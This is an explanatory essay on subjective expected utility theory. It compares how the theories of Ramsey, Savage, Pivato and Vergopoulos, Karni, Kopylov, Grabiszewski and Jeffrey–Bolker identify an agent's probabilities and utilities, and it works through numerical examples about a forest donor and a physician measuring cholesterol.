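Ramsey's theory of 1926 starts with an "ethically neutral" proposition, one that the agent doesn't care about for its own sake. Ramsey gives this proposition a probability of 1/2 if the agent is indifferent between getting the better of two prizes if it is true and the worse if it is false, and getting them the other way round. He then uses the proposition to measure utilities. In his system, as later in Richard Jeffrey's, value belongs to propositions and ultimately to whole worlds. Ramsey's system therefore doesn't need a constant act for each consequence, as Gaifman and Liu note.

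The coin in the sealed room is a good candidate for the donor. She doesn't care whether it lands heads.

Some of Ramsey's successors tried to define neutrality by choices alone, calling an event neutral if the agent is indifferent to swapping the prizes, whatever they are. Baccelli shows that this isn't enough. An agent might think heads has a probability of only 1/3 but care twice as much about everything if the coin lands heads. If its utilities are multiplied by 3/2 for heads and 3/4 for tails, each side gets a total weight of 1/2, and the agent is still indifferent to every swap. Ramsey's own definition requires the agent not to care whether the coin lands heads or tails, but Baccelli argues that this is again an assumption about what the agent values, made to exclude state-dependent utility.

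It is reasonable to assume that the donor's coin is neutral, since a coin toss in a sealed room would be an odd reason to care twice as much about a forest. But an agent that cared about every detail of the world, including how coins land, would have no neutral proposition to use. And even if the coin is neutral, X's honesty may not be. The wary donor cares about coins no more than the original donor does, and comparing X with a bet on coins still gives 0.7 instead of her real probability of 0.5.

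### A theorem with only two constant acts

Gaifman and Liu keep most of Savage's theory but drop the requirement that every consequence have a constant act. They prove that two constant acts are enough if the agent prefers one to the other. Every consequence that some act yields with positive probability then gets a utility, and expected utility determines the agent's preferences among acts with finitely many consequences.

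We could offer the donor bets with two prizes, "a public agency protects the forest, and the donor pays 1" and "the forest is lost, and the donor pays 1". Both can occur whether or not X is honest. We give them utilities of 1 and 0, and infer from the donor's choices among the bets that the donor's probability that X is honest is 0.7.

We can now find the utility of "an honest X protects the forest, and the donor pays 1". Giving to X yields this consequence if X is honest and a lost forest if it isn't. We compare giving to X with an arrangement in which the agency protects the forest if some event occurs, and the forest is lost otherwise. Suppose the donor is indifferent between the two when the event has probability 0.63, so that giving to X is worth 0.63. A lost forest has utility 0, and X is honest with probability 0.7, so the consequence has a utility of 0.63/0.7 = 0.9. She would slightly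 prefer the agency to protect the forest. We found this utility without having to imagine an honest X in a state where X is dishonest.

The theorem doesn't cover acts with infinitely many consequences, though Gaifman and Liu think that real decisions never require them. That limit doesn't affect the donor. The more serious limit is that the theorem still requires two consequences that can each occur in every state. If consequences are complete worlds, there are no such consequences, so the theorem doesn't apply. An agent that values the whole world can use the theorem only if we can describe at least two consequences more coarsely, and if the agent's preference between them is the same given any event that isn't null.

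The theorem also doesn't help with the wary donor. If she values protection by the agency at 14 when X is honest and at 6 when X isn't, her preferences satisfy all the theorem's conditions, and the theorem still assigns her a probability of 0.7.

### Evidence beyond ordinary choices

The wary donor's choices among possible acts don't reveal her real probability, so we need other evidence to find it. Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind worked on this problem in 1983, and Baccelli explains a theorem by Karni and Schmeidler that uses preferences between hypothetical lotteries. These lotteries determine both the state and the prize with stated probabilities, so the agent can set its own beliefs aside.

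For example, we ask the donor to imagine that X is honest with probability r, and then ask whether she would rather have the forest protected only if X is honest or only if it isn't. The original donor is indifferent when r is 0.5, because the forest is worth 10 to her in both cases. The wary donor is indifferent when r is 0.3, since 0.3 × 14 = 0.7 × 6.

We can combine these answers with the donors' ordinary preferences to find their probabilities. For both donors, protecting the forest adds 7 to expected utility through the states in which X is honest and 3 through the states in which it isn't. Each number is a probability multiplied by the forest's value in those states. The original donor values the forest at 10 in both cases, which gives probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. The wary donor values it at 14 if X is honest and 6 if it isn't, which gives 0.5 and 0.5.

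None of these lotteries involves a contradiction, because every outcome is a way the world could be. *State-Dependent Utilities* proves a similar theorem without assuming that any prize has the same value in every state, so an agent can care about complete worlds. The theorem does assume that the agent's hypothetical preferences match its real ones within each state.

It also gives up the aim of deriving beliefs from choices alone. The question about r is what the donor would choose if she had different beliefs, which nobody can observe. The full theorem also requires preferences between lotteries in which X has different chances of being honest. Baccelli points out that no choice corresponds to such a preference, because a person always chooses with one set of beliefs. As with Savage's hypothetical questions, this is a smaller problem for a donor examining her own values than for an outsider.

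Choices can provide the missing evidence if the agent can influence the event. Suppose the donor can improve X's management at no cost to herself, raising the probability that X is honest from 0.7 to 0.9. Any alternative description that multiplies her utilities by a if X is honest and by b if it isn't must now give probabilities that add up to 1 in both situations:

0.7/a + 0.3/b = 1 and 0.9/a + 0.1/b = 1

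The only solution is a = b = 1. The wary donor's factors of 1.4 and 0.6 satisfy the left-hand equation but not the right-hand one. Baccelli proves a general version of this result, assuming that the factors don't also vary with the act. Without that assumption, we could again redescribe the donor as Lewis's argument suggests.

Baccelli shows that choices can also reveal the beliefs of some agents that can't affect the events, provided they don't maximise expected utility. One kind considers several probabilities and judges each act by whichever makes it look worst. But he concludes that if an agent can't affect the events and does maximise expected utility, its choices can't identify its probabilities.

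Letting the donor influence X's honesty is also a problem, because X's honesty is then no longer a state in Savage's sense. And she can't influence what is already settled, such as how many leaves fell in the forest on a day a thousand years ago, so this method can never reveal what she believes about it.

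## Is there a theorem for an agent with limited senses and limited acts?

Savage's theorem requires the donor to rank acts she could never carry out and to have preferences given events she could never observe. In *Subjective expected utility with imperfect perception* (2018, published in the *Journal of Mathematical Economics* in 2020), the economists Marcus Pivato and Vassili Vergopoulos prove a theorem that drops most of these requirements. Their agent has only certain instruments, all slightly inaccurate, and can choose only certain acts.

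Pivato and Vergopoulos give the example of Dr Ali, who must choose a drug for a patient. How well each drug works changes gradually with the patient's blood chemistry, so no drug could cure everyone below some exact cholesterol level and do nothing for everyone above it. Savage's theory counts this impossible drug as an act and requires Dr Ali to rank it. If she prefers drug A to the impossible drug, and the impossible drug to drug B, transitivity requires her to prefer A to B. Pivato and Vergopoulos ask why comparisons with an impossible drug should affect her choice between two real ones.

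Pivato and Vergopoulos also doubt that preferences given an unobservable event mean anything. Savage defines these preferences using acts that depend on the event, and Pivato and Vergopoulos's first objection is that many such acts are infeasible. Their second objection therefore depends on the first, and someone willing to rank imaginary acts, as Savage was, can reject both.

### Measuring cholesterol

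Dr Ali can measure a patient's HDL and LDL cholesterol, each to the nearest milligram per decilitre. Each instrument also has a random error of up to 0.3, which she can reduce to 0.05 by repeating the measurement. Her HDL instrument reads 8, so the measured value is between 7.5 and 8.5. She repeats this measurement, so the true level is between 7.45 and 8.55. Her LDL instrument reads 11, and she doesn't repeat that measurement, so the true level is between 10.2 and 11.8. If we plot the two levels on a graph, the patient's true levels are somewhere in a box.

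To prescribe the right drug, Dr Ali needs to know whether the two levels add up to less than 20. She has no instrument that measures the total, and the line where the total is exactly 20 cuts through the box.

With these readings, she could nearly solve the problem by repeating both measurements many times. The box would shrink towards 7.5 to 8.5 by 10.5 to 11.5, and the line would touch it only at a corner. But if the readings were 8 and 12, the line would run diagonally across the box from corner to corner, and she could not learn which side of the line the patient was on by repeating the measurements.

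In Pivato and Vergopoulos's model, a measurement assigns a number to each state. A small change in the state must change the number only slightly, and some small change must be able to move the number up or down. The instrument divides the possible numbers at finitely many thresholds, and the agent learns only which interval the number is in. She can make the instrument's random error as small as she likes but never zero, so a state whose number is exactly on a threshold could be read as being in the interval on either side.

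They therefore leave the thresholds out of the cells. One HDL cell contains the levels between 7.5 and 8.5, the next contains those between 8.5 and 9.5, and a level of exactly 8.5 belongs to neither. They call this kind of division a regular partition. When the agent joins these two cells with "or", the result includes the threshold between them, so it contains every level between 7.5 and 9.5. When she observes a cell, she knows only that the state is in the cell or on its edge.

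The observable events are those Dr Ali can build from the cells of her instruments using "and", "or" and "not" finitely many times. They form a Boolean algebra. Each event in her algebra is a finite combination of boxes, so it has only horizontal and vertical edges. "The total is below 20" has a diagonal edge, so it doesn't belong to the algebra, however closely she spaces her thresholds. It would belong if she had an instrument that measured the total.

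### Acts without jumps

Pivato and Vergopoulos allow only continuous acts, so similar states lead to similar outcomes. This excludes the impossible drug, but also "prescribe drug A if HDL is below 8.5, otherwise drug B", because the outcome can jump at 8.5. Dr Ali can carry out something very close to this plan by looking at her instrument first. Savage would call the plan a derived act. Pivato and Vergopoulos instead give her a separate ranking of drugs for each event she might observe. In another paper they allow acts whose outcomes jump from one cell to the next.

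Savage starts with a single ranking of acts and derives from it the agent's preferences given each event. Pivato and Vergopoulos have to assume that these preferences exist, so their agent needs a separate ranking for each event, though it ranks far fewer acts than Savage's agent does.

They also assume that every constant act is feasible. For Dr Ali, this means there is a treatment for every possible state of health that would produce it in any patient, whatever their blood chemistry. This assumption is strange because the theory is meant to avoid imaginary drugs.

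The set of feasible acts must also satisfy a richness condition, which replaces Savage's free combination of acts. Suppose one act yields an outcome of 6 whenever HDL is below 8.5, and another yields 2 whenever HDL is above 8.5. No continuous act can do both. The condition instead requires a feasible act that yields 6 below 8.5, falls steeply just above it, and then yields slightly less than 2 at higher levels, so that the agent considers this act exactly as good as a constant 2 if HDL is above 8.5. Smooth curves can easily meet this condition, but polynomials can't, because a polynomial that equals 6 at every level below 8.5 equals 6 everywhere.

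### The axioms and the first theorem

Given each observable event, the agent's ranking of acts must be complete and transitive, and she must prefer at least one act to another. Pivato and Vergopoulos add six axioms.

- Certainty equivalents: Given any observable event, every act is exactly as good as some outcome for certain.
- Measurability: For any outcome, the set of better outcomes and the set of worse outcomes are both observable.
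- Dominance: Given an observable event, an act is at least as good as another if its outcome is at least as good in every state of the event. A better outcome for certain is strictly better than a worse one.
- Separability: If two acts are equally good given one part of an event, the agent's preference between them given the whole event is the same as her preference given the other part.
- Continuity: If the agent strictly prefers one act to another given an event, a small enough change in how good an act is on each part of the event does not overturn the preference.
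- Tradeoff consistency: If one improvement in the outcome is worth at least as much as another when both occur in one event, it isn't worth less when both occur in a different event.

Their Theorem 1 shows that the agent satisfies these axioms if and only if there are a probability P, defined on the observable events, and a continuous utility u such that, for any feasible acts f and g and any observable event B:

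f is at least as good as g given B if and only if E[u(f) | B] ≥ E[u(g) | B]

Here E[u(f) | B] is the expected utility of f given B. Only one P fits the agent's preferences, and u is unique except for its origin and scale. Every observable event except the impossible one has a positive probability, because separability and dominance together rule out null events. Savage's theory requires utility to be bounded, but this theorem doesn't, because its acts are bounded. Pivato and Vergopoulos also prove a version that allows unbounded acts but requires bounded utility.

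P is finitely additive, except that joining two cells with "or" also includes any threshold they share. For example, if an HDL level is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the cells "below 0.5" and "above 0.5" each have probability 1/2, and joining them gives the whole range, including 0.5.

They prove the theorem by dividing the states into cells and choosing an outcome for each cell. The richness condition guarantees a feasible act that, given each cell, is as good as the outcome chosen for that cell. A 1988 theorem by Peter Wakker then gives a utility for each outcome and a probability for each cell. Separability ensures that these numbers are the same however the states are divided.

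P6 fails for sensors with finitely many readings, but the theorem doesn't need it because outcomes vary continuously even if readings don't. The donor's audit has only two results, but suppose we can offer her any sum of money after either one. If every unit of money matters equally to her, she will give up 1 unit after a clean audit only if she gets at least 2.23 units after one that isn't clean. Since 0.69 × 1 is about 0.31 × 2.23, this shows that she thinks a clean audit has probability 0.69. We could not find this number with only three possible consequences.

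P is unique only if each outcome has the same utility in every state, as in Savage's theory. The axioms don't exclude someone like the wary donor, who cares more about everything if Organisation X is honest. Tradeoff consistency compares improvements within an event, so multiplying all of an event's utilities by the same number makes no difference.

### A state space made of observations

Theorem 2 uses the same axioms but describes the agent's beliefs with an ordinary probability measure, in which the probabilities of infinitely many separate events also add up. Pivato and Vergopoulos construct new states out of the observable events. Each new state labels every observable event true or false in a logically consistent way. For example, if a state labels "HDL is below 8.5" and "LDL is above 11.5" true, it must also label "HDL is below 8.5 and LDL is above 11.5" true. Together, the new states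 form the Stone space of the algebra of observable events.

They suggest thinking of the original states as ways the world could really be and the new ones as ways the agent could experience it. Suppose Dr Ali measures only HDL but can set her thresholds anywhere. A level of exactly 8.5 is one original state, but it corresponds to two new states, one where "above 8.5" is true and one where "below 8.5" is true. Each drug has the same outcome in both, and Dr Ali chooses the drug with the highest expected utility over the new states.

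Theorem 2 needs a stronger assumption than Theorem 1, though it seems well suited to an agent that knows the world only through its senses. The observable events must be fine enough to locate any original state as closely as we like. So if the original states include the patient's triglyceride level, Dr Ali must have an instrument that responds to it. Pivato and Vergopoulos say in their introduction that she may be unable to measure triglycerides, and in that case Theorem 2 doesn't apply.

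### Events outside the algebra

Theorem 1 gives no probability to "the total is below 20". If Dr Ali's readings are 8 and 12 and she can't divide the box any further, her preferences are compatible with any probability from 0 to 1 that the total is below 20. If she can divide each side into 100 equal intervals, she gets 10,000 small boxes. Of these, 4,950 are entirely below the line and the line cuts through 100. If she considers all the small boxes equally likely, the probability of being below the line must be between 0.495 and 0.505 to be consistent with her other probabilities.

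Finer divisions don't help if no instrument responds to what we are interested in. No box of HDL and LDL levels lies entirely inside or outside the event "triglycerides are high", so the probabilities of the boxes set no limits on the event's probability. Likewise, the probabilities of the audit results set no limits on the probability that X is honest unless we also know the audit's error rates, which the algebra doesn't contain.

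### Does the agent have to perceive outcomes?

Pivato and Vergopoulos treat outcomes like states, so the agent observes them only through regular partitions. Their measurability axiom requires that she can tell whether what she got is better than any given outcome. They justify this on the grounds that she is aware of her own preferences. But she can know her preferences without knowing what she got. The donor, for example, knows that she would rather the forest survived, but she will never find out whether it did.

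They also require that an act's outcome reveal nothing about the state beyond what the agent's instruments could have revealed. Together with the measurability axiom, this means the event that an act reaches any given level of utility must be observable.

The donor's gift to X fails this test. Pivato and Vergopoulos's theorem requires outcomes that vary continuously, so suppose that X spends some fraction of its money on the forest and the same fraction of the forest survives. More than half of the forest then survives exactly when X spends more than half of its money on it. The donor cares whether this happens but can't observe it, so the theorem doesn't cover the gift to X. It does cover the gift to Organisation Y, which is a constant act.

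The same requirement excludes a drug that works better the lower the total of HDL and LDL is, if Dr Ali can't measure the total, because the patient's recovery would reveal it. It allows a drug whose effect depends on whichever level is higher, because "both levels are below 10" is a box. So the theorem doesn't cover the case that seemed to need it, where the right choice depends on which side of the diagonal line the patient is on.

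We could call an event observable if some possible instrument could detect it, whether or not the agent has that instrument. Pivato and Vergopoulos prove a version of their theorem in which every regular event counts as observable, and the measurability axiom then simply requires similar outcomes to be similarly good. The donor's gift to X could then be a feasible act, but the observable events would no longer reflect the limits of her senses.

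### Karni's patient

Karni (2008), in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, also limits what the agent observes and does, and tries to find the agent's probabilities without assuming that money is worth the same in every state. He replaces Savage's states with observations (such as the result of a blood test), actions (such as a diet or an exercise programme) and effects (such as whether the agent has a heart attack). The agent can also bet money on the effects, which in this example means buying insurance. The agent chooses a strategy, which assigns an action and a bet to each possible observation, including the observation that brings no new information.

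An effect isn't a state in Savage's sense, because the agent's actions can make it more or less likely. Karni proves that if the agent's preferences among strategies satisfy seven axioms, the agent values an action a and a bet b, after observing x, at

Σ π(θ | x, a) · u(b(θ), θ) + v(a)

where the sum is over the effects θ. Here π is the probability of the effect, u is the utility of the payment together with the effect, and v is how pleasant or unpleasant the action is in itself. The agent values a whole strategy by averaging these values over the possible observations.

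To separate probabilities from utilities, Karni looks for what he calls constant utility bets, which exactly compensate the agent for each effect. Suppose a heart attack is as bad for a patient as losing 10 units of money, and exercising is as bad as losing 1. After a bad blood test, exercise would lower his risk of a heart attack from 0.3 to 0.1, and after a good one from 0.1 to 0.05. The value of exercising then depends on his insurance:

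| Insurance payment after a heart attack | Value of exercising after a bad test | Value of exercising after a good test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1 | 0.05 × 10 − 1 = −0.5 |
| 4 | 0.2 × 6 − 1 = 0.2 | 0.05 × 6 − 1 = −0.7 |
| 10 | −1 | −1 |

The test result makes no difference to how he feels about exercise only when the insurance pays 10. At that payout he is equally well off with or without a heart attack, so his choice depends only on whether he likes exercising. We can therefore find the constant utility bet from his choices, and we can test whether money is worth the same to him in sickness and in health instead of assuming that it is.

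We can then find his probabilities by offering him small changes to this insurance. If he has had a bad test and isn't going to exercise, he will accept as much as 0.43 less if he has no heart attack in exchange for 1 more if he has one, because 0.7 × 0.43 is about 0.3 × 1. Karni shows that his probabilities are unique if his actions can influence the effects enough, for the same reason that letting the donor improve X's management would reveal her probabilities.

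The method depends on paying people according to what happens to them, so it can't insure the donor against a loss she will never discover. A prize she can't perceive, such as the protection of a second forest whenever the first is lost, could compensate her. But Karni's bets pay money, so his theorem doesn't cover such prizes.

### Probabilities for only some events

Neither of these theorems covers the donor's gift, because both assume that the agent can perceive the results it cares about. Kopylov's *Subjective Probabilities on “Small” Domains* (2003; published in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in 2007) doesn't assume this. He wanted to allow for people who can't or won't assign a probability to every event.

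In one of his examples, an urn contains 100 balls, each blue, green, red or yellow. The agent knows that 60 are blue or green and that 60 are blue or yellow, so 40 are red or yellow and 40 are green or red. But the number of green balls could be anything from 0 to 40. The agent therefore has definite probabilities for "blue or green" and for "green or red", but not for their intersection, "green".

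Kopylov calls a family of events a mosaic if it contains the certain event and the complement of each of its events, and if, whenever finitely many of its events partition the states, it also contains the union of any two of them. Unlike a Boolean algebra, a mosaic doesn't need to contain the overlap of two of its events.

The same structure can describe an agent that can make either of two observations but not both. Suppose the donor can afford only one audit, from either of two firms. She can find out whether the first firm gives X a clean result or whether the second does, but not whether both would. Pivato and Vergopoulos's algebra always includes the event that both results are clean, so they assume the agent can combine all its measurements.

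Kopylov restricts Savage's first six postulates to acts that depend only on events in the mosaic. He proves that an agent satisfies them if and only if it maximises expected utility among these acts, with a unique probability on the mosaic. The restricted postulates don't constrain how the agent ranks other acts. His version of P6 still requires the mosaic to contain events of arbitrarily small probability, so the events a coarse sensor can distinguish aren't enough alone to satisfy it.

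This theorem doesn't require the agent to observe the events in the mosaic. The donor's mosaic can consist of "X is honest", the results of finitely many coin tosses in the sealed room, and everything she can build from these with "and", "or" and "not". If she satisfies the restricted postulates, her ranking of acts that depend on these events gives a probability of 0.7 that X is honest. She doesn't have to rank bets on the leaves that fell in the forest a thousand years ago, or on anything else she has no opinion about. But she still has to rank acts she can't carry out, such as giving to X if X is honest and to Y otherwise.

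### Fewer acts, weaker conclusions

When we leave out an act, we also lose the agent's comparisons between that act and others. Some of these comparisons might have shown that the agent doesn't maximise expected utility, and others might have narrowed down its probabilities. With fewer acts, a representation is therefore easier to find, but we learn less from it.

Suppose the donor ranks only four acts: giving to X, giving to Y, and two constant acts that yield a protected forest and an unprotected forest, each for a payment of 1. She ranks the protected forest first, then Y, then X, then the unprotected forest. If we set the utilities of the best and worst at 1 and 0, her ranking is compatible with any probability strictly between 0 and 1 that X is honest, because we can always give Y a utility slightly closer to 1 than X's. We could narrow the range by adding more acts, as we did earlier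 with Organisation Z.

*On the Rejectability of the Subjective Expected Utility Theory* (Grabiszewski, 2016) considers what happens if the researcher may also choose the states. Suppose there are finitely many acts and consequences, and the agent's ranking of acts is complete and transitive and includes the constant acts. Suppose also that whenever an act's possible consequences are not all equally good, the agent ranks the act strictly between the best and the worst of them. Then there is a set of states, and a probability on it, for which the agent maximises expected utility. *Constructive Decision Theory* (Blume, Easley and Halpern, 2021) takes this to show that the existence of an expected utility representation has "little empirical content".

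Grabiszewski first assigns each act a number so that the numbers match the agent's ranking. For each act, he then finds probabilities for its consequences that make its expected utility equal its number. Finally, he creates a state for every combination of one consequence per act and treats the consequences of different acts as independent.

He applies this to a three-ball version of Daniel Ellsberg's experiment. One ball is red, and the other two are green or blue in unknown proportions. People tend to prefer betting on red to betting on green, but prefer betting on "green or blue" to betting on "red or blue". If the only states are the three colours, no assignment of probabilities fits both preferences, because the first requires red to be more likely than green and the second requires the opposite.

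Grabiszewski's procedure produces 16 states, including absurd ones in which the ball is both red and green. Only three of the 16 correspond to drawing a ball of one colour, and their total probability is about 0.18. But he also shows that one absurd state is enough to explain the preferences, and that its probability can be as small as we like. In this state, the bets on red and on "green or blue" win and the other two lose. If its probability is 0.01 and each colour has probability 0.33, the bet on red has a 0.34 chance of winning, compared with 0.33 for green, and "green or blue" has a 0.67 chance, compared with 0.66 for "red or blue".

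Expected utility theory can still be refuted. A traveller might prefer a holiday in Hawaii that could be good or bad to one in Georgia that will certainly be good, because she wants to find out what Hawaii is like. That preference violates Grabiszewski's last condition. Offering people more bets can also show that they give the absurd state zero probability. Grabiszewski concludes that an experiment meant to reject the theory should include enough extra choices to rule out such states.

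People's preferences after receiving information can also reveal how they divide up the possibilities. Minardi and Savochkin (2016), in *Subjective Contingencies and Limited Bayesian Updating*, imagine an investor in a company that will pay a dividend of $4, $2 or $1. She buys an option that pays off only if the dividend is $4. After a report of low profits, she will pay no more than $1 for a share, even though profits might be low because the company is expanding and will later pay $4. An analyst who includes the expansion in the states can't explain her choices by any probability, but he can infer that her picture of the company is simpler than his.

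Blume and colleagues don't choose the states in advance. Their agent ranks simple programs of the form "if the test is positive, do this, otherwise do that". These programs are close to what an agent with limited senses can choose. They prove that if the ranking satisfies certain axioms, there are states, outcomes, a probability and a utility that represent it. The ranking can even be incomplete, though the representation is then less precise.

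With one audit and two possible gifts, the donor has four programs to rank:

| If the audit is clean | If it isn't clean | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Give to X | Give to Y | 7.78 |
| Give to Y | Give to Y | 7 |
| Give to X | Give to X | 6 |
| Give to Y | Give to X | 5.22 |

We calculated these numbers from her concern for the forest and her probability of 0.7 that X is honest. But someone who has never thought about forests could rank the programs in the same order. Suppose he thinks X is as likely to pass an audit as to fail it. He values giving to X at 1 more than giving to Y if X has just passed an audit, and at 2 less if it has just failed one, only because he likes to follow an auditor's advice. We could tell the two people apart by offering a gift that protects the forest without an audit. The donor would pay more for it the more likely it was to succeed.

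## Can utility attach to propositions about the world instead?

Savage's theory produces contradictory acts because it separates states from consequences and then combines them in every possible way. In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a theory without this separation. The mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied its representation theorem, which he interpreted in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (1967).

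In the Jeffrey–Bolker theory, an agent's beliefs and preferences are both about propositions. A proposition is a claim that is either true or false, and we can think of it as the set of possible worlds in which it is true. "The forest is protected" therefore has both a probability and a value, which Jeffrey calls its desirability, whether or not anyone ever sees the forest. Acts are propositions too. "I give to X" differs from "it will rain" only in that the donor can make the first one true.

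No proposition has to be a final consequence. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, discusses one of Savage's own consequences, a refreshing swim with friends. The swimmer might get cramp and might then drown, so how good the swim is depends on how likely each of these is. We can always divide a proposition further in this way, and its desirability is an average over the parts.

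### Desirability as an average

Suppose that A can be true in several ways, A₁, A₂ and so on, and that exactly one of them is true if A is. Then

Des(A) = Σ P(Aᵢ | A) · Des(Aᵢ)

where P(Aᵢ | A) is the probability of Aᵢ given A. For the donor's gifts, this gives the same values as Savage's theory, 6 for Organisation X and 7 for Y, because she doesn't think her choice of gift tells her anything about X's honesty.

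To find the desirability of a proposition that isn't an act, we also need to know how likely she thinks she is to choose each gift. Suppose she is undecided and gives each a probability of 0.5.

| Proposition | Probability | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| She gives to X and the forest is protected | 0.35 | 9 |
| She gives to X and the forest is lost | 0.15 | −1 |
| She gives to Y | 0.5 | 7 |
| The forest is protected | 0.85 | (0.35 × 9 + 0.5 × 7)/0.85 ≈ 7.82 |
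| X is honest | 0.7 | (0.35 × 9 + 0.35 × 7)/0.7 = 8 |
| Her report reads "protected" | 1 | 6.5 |

We can think of a proposition's desirability as how good it would be to learn that it is true, although the donor will never learn most of these things. Learning the contents of her report would be no better than learning nothing, because she is already certain of them. News that the forest is protected is only 8.82 better than news that it is lost, rather than 10, because it would also be evidence that she had paid for Y.

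For the donor who values only her observations, "the forest is lost" has a desirability of 9 and "the forest is protected" has 7.82, because a lost forest would mean that she had chosen the cheaper gift. Among cases in which she gives to X, she is indifferent between the two, whereas the first donor values a lost forest at −1 and a protected one at 9.

Some of Savage's imaginary acts also become ordinary propositions. The donor can't choose to give to X if it is honest and to Y otherwise, but she might happen to give that way. The proposition that she does has a desirability of (0.35 × 9 + 0.15 × 7)/0.5 = 8.4, the same value as the corresponding act has in Savage's theory.

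Philosophers disagree about whether an agent can sensibly assign probabilities to her own acts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, Isaac Levi argued that she can't, while James Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz argued that such probabilities are meaningful and often necessary for deliberation. In the donor's case, these probabilities don't affect the value of either gift, but they do affect the value of other propositions. For example, if she became 90% sure that she would give to Y, the desirability of "the forest is protected" would fall to about 7.14.

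### Averaging and impartiality

Bolker's theorem assumes that the agent ranks all propositions except impossible ones, and that the ranking is complete, transitive and continuous. If the propositions include A and B, they must also include "not A" and "A or B", and "or" must be able to join infinitely many propositions. Each ranked proposition must also divide into more specific ones, which the coins in the sealed room make possible.

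There are two further axioms:

- Averaging: If A and B can't both be true and the agent prefers A to B, then "A or B" ranks strictly between them. If she is indifferent between A and B, "A or B" is exactly as good as each.
- Impartiality: Suppose A and B are equally good and can't both be true. Take a third proposition C that is incompatible with both and not equally good. If "A or C" is exactly as good as "B or C", the same must hold for any other proposition we could have used as C.

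Averaging is easy to accept. "I give to X or to Y" has a desirability of 6.5, between 6 and 7.

Impartiality lets us compare probabilities, as P4 does in Savage's theory. "She gives to Y and X is honest" and "she gives to Y and X is not honest" both have a desirability of 7. We can join each of them, with "or", to "she gives to X and the forest is lost", which has a desirability of −1. The first combination is worth (0.35 × 7 − 0.15)/0.5 = 4.6, and the second is worth (0.15 × 7 − 0.15)/0.3 = 3. The more likely the good part is, the less the bad part lowers the average. So if she prefers the first combination, we can tell that she thinks X is more likely to be honest than not, without offering her a bet.

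This explanation already assumes that value is a probability-weighted average, which is what the theorem is supposed to prove. Jeffrey admitted that the impartiality axiom was "there because we need it". Broome thinks it is neither better nor worse than P4 in this respect. In his 1998 talk *The Logic of Decision*, Bolker still listed doing without impartiality as a philosophical challenge.

If the agent's ranking meets these conditions, there is a probability function and a desirability function such that she prefers whichever of two propositions has the higher desirability. The theorem doesn't need constant acts or contradictory ones.

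Jeffrey's theory also doesn't require an agent to find states that are independent of what she does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives the example of a smoker deciding whether to quit. How long she will live can't be a state in Savage's theory, because smoking affects it, so the states would have to describe how her body responds to smoking. In Jeffrey's theory, she can consider how likely a long life is if she quits and if she doesn't.

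### Looser probabilities

The price is that the agent's ranking usually fits many different probabilities. Given any P and Des that fit, we can replace them with

P′(A) = P(A) · (c · Des(A) + d)

Des′(A) = (a · Des(A) + b)/(c · Des(A) + d)

for any numbers a, b, c and d such that ad − bc is positive, every new probability is positive, and the certain proposition still has probability 1. Savage's theory allows only changes with c = 0 and d = 1, which leave probabilities alone.

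For the undecided donor, we can set a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.1 and d = 0.35:

| Proposition | Original probability | Original desirability | New probability | New desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She gives to X and the forest is protected | 0.35 | 9 | 0.4375 | 7.2 |
| She gives to X and the forest is lost | 0.15 | −1 | 0.0375 | −4 |
| She gives to X | 0.5 | 6 | 0.475 | 6.32 |
| She gives to Y | 0.5 | 7 | 0.525 | 6.67 |
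| The forest is protected | 0.85 | 7.82 | 0.9625 | 6.91 |

Both descriptions rank every proposition in the same order. In the new one, she minds losing the forest more but thinks it less likely. The descriptions differ even in which propositions are equally likely, since only in the original does she think she is as likely to choose X as Y. Her probability that X is honest rises from 0.7 to 0.805, and with other values of c it could be anything strictly between 0.28 and 0.84.

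The new description doesn't fit Savage's theory because it makes the probability of X's honesty depend on her gift. She now thinks X is honest with probability 0.92 if she gives to X and 0.7 if she gives to Y, whereas a state in Savage's theory has the same probability whatever she does. Broome gives the general explanation, which comes from Bolker and Jeffrey. Savage's agent ranks acts that attach any consequence to any event, even an act that makes tomorrow's weather depend on a coin toss. The theory can determine probabilities so precisely because of these extra preferences. When Jeffrey's agent joins two propositions with "or", each keeps the probability it already has.

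The formula leaves a proposition's probability unchanged if the proposition is exactly as desirable as the certain one. The first hidden coin therefore still lands heads with probability 1/2, because the donor doesn't care how it lands. But the probabilities of the facts she does care about aren't fixed, which is unfortunate for an agent that values the world.

One of several ways to make the probabilities unique is to require desirability to have no upper or lower limit. Then c must be 0, since otherwise c · Des(A) + d would be negative for some proposition. Savage's theory can't allow unbounded utility, because his agent could build a gamble with infinite expected utility by attaching ever better prizes to ever less likely events. Jeffrey's agent doesn't have to rank such gambles. But the requirement doesn't help our donor, whose desirabilities lie between −1 and 9. Broome also finds it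 unclear what it would mean for someone's preferences to be unbounded.

Joyce thinks Jeffrey's theory is right not to derive unique beliefs from preferences alone, and he proposes adding conditions on which propositions the agent considers more likely than others. In the donor's case, it is enough to know that she considers X's honesty independent of her choice of gift. Then c must be 0, and her probability is 0.7. Richard Bradley obtains uniqueness by adding conditional propositions, of the form "if A, then B", and axioms about them. A list of such conditionals resembles one of Savage's acts because it specifies what happens in each case.

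The donor's ranking of propositions can show a preference that her ranking of possible acts doesn't. The original donor doesn't care whether X is honest if she gives to Y. The wary donor, who has the same preferences among acts, values a gift to Y at 9.8 if X is honest and 4.2 if it isn't, so she would rather X were honest. Jeffrey's theory distinguishes the two donors, but nobody could tell them apart by their choices, because neither can make X honest.

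### Good news and good decisions

Jeffrey's formula can also recommend an act because it would be good news, even if it wouldn't cause anything good. In David Lewis's example, which Broome discusses, you and your twin each choose to be nice or nasty. You each get 5 if you are both nice and 1 if you are both nasty. If only one of you is nasty, the nasty one gets 7 and the nice one gets 0. You care only about your own payoff, and you think so alike that you will probably make the same choice.

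Suppose the chance of a match is 0.9. Acting nicely then has a desirability of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and acting nastily has 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6. But most people think you should act nastily, because you can't influence your twin and acting nastily gets you more whatever she does. Savage's theory gives the same answer if we treat your twin's choices as states.

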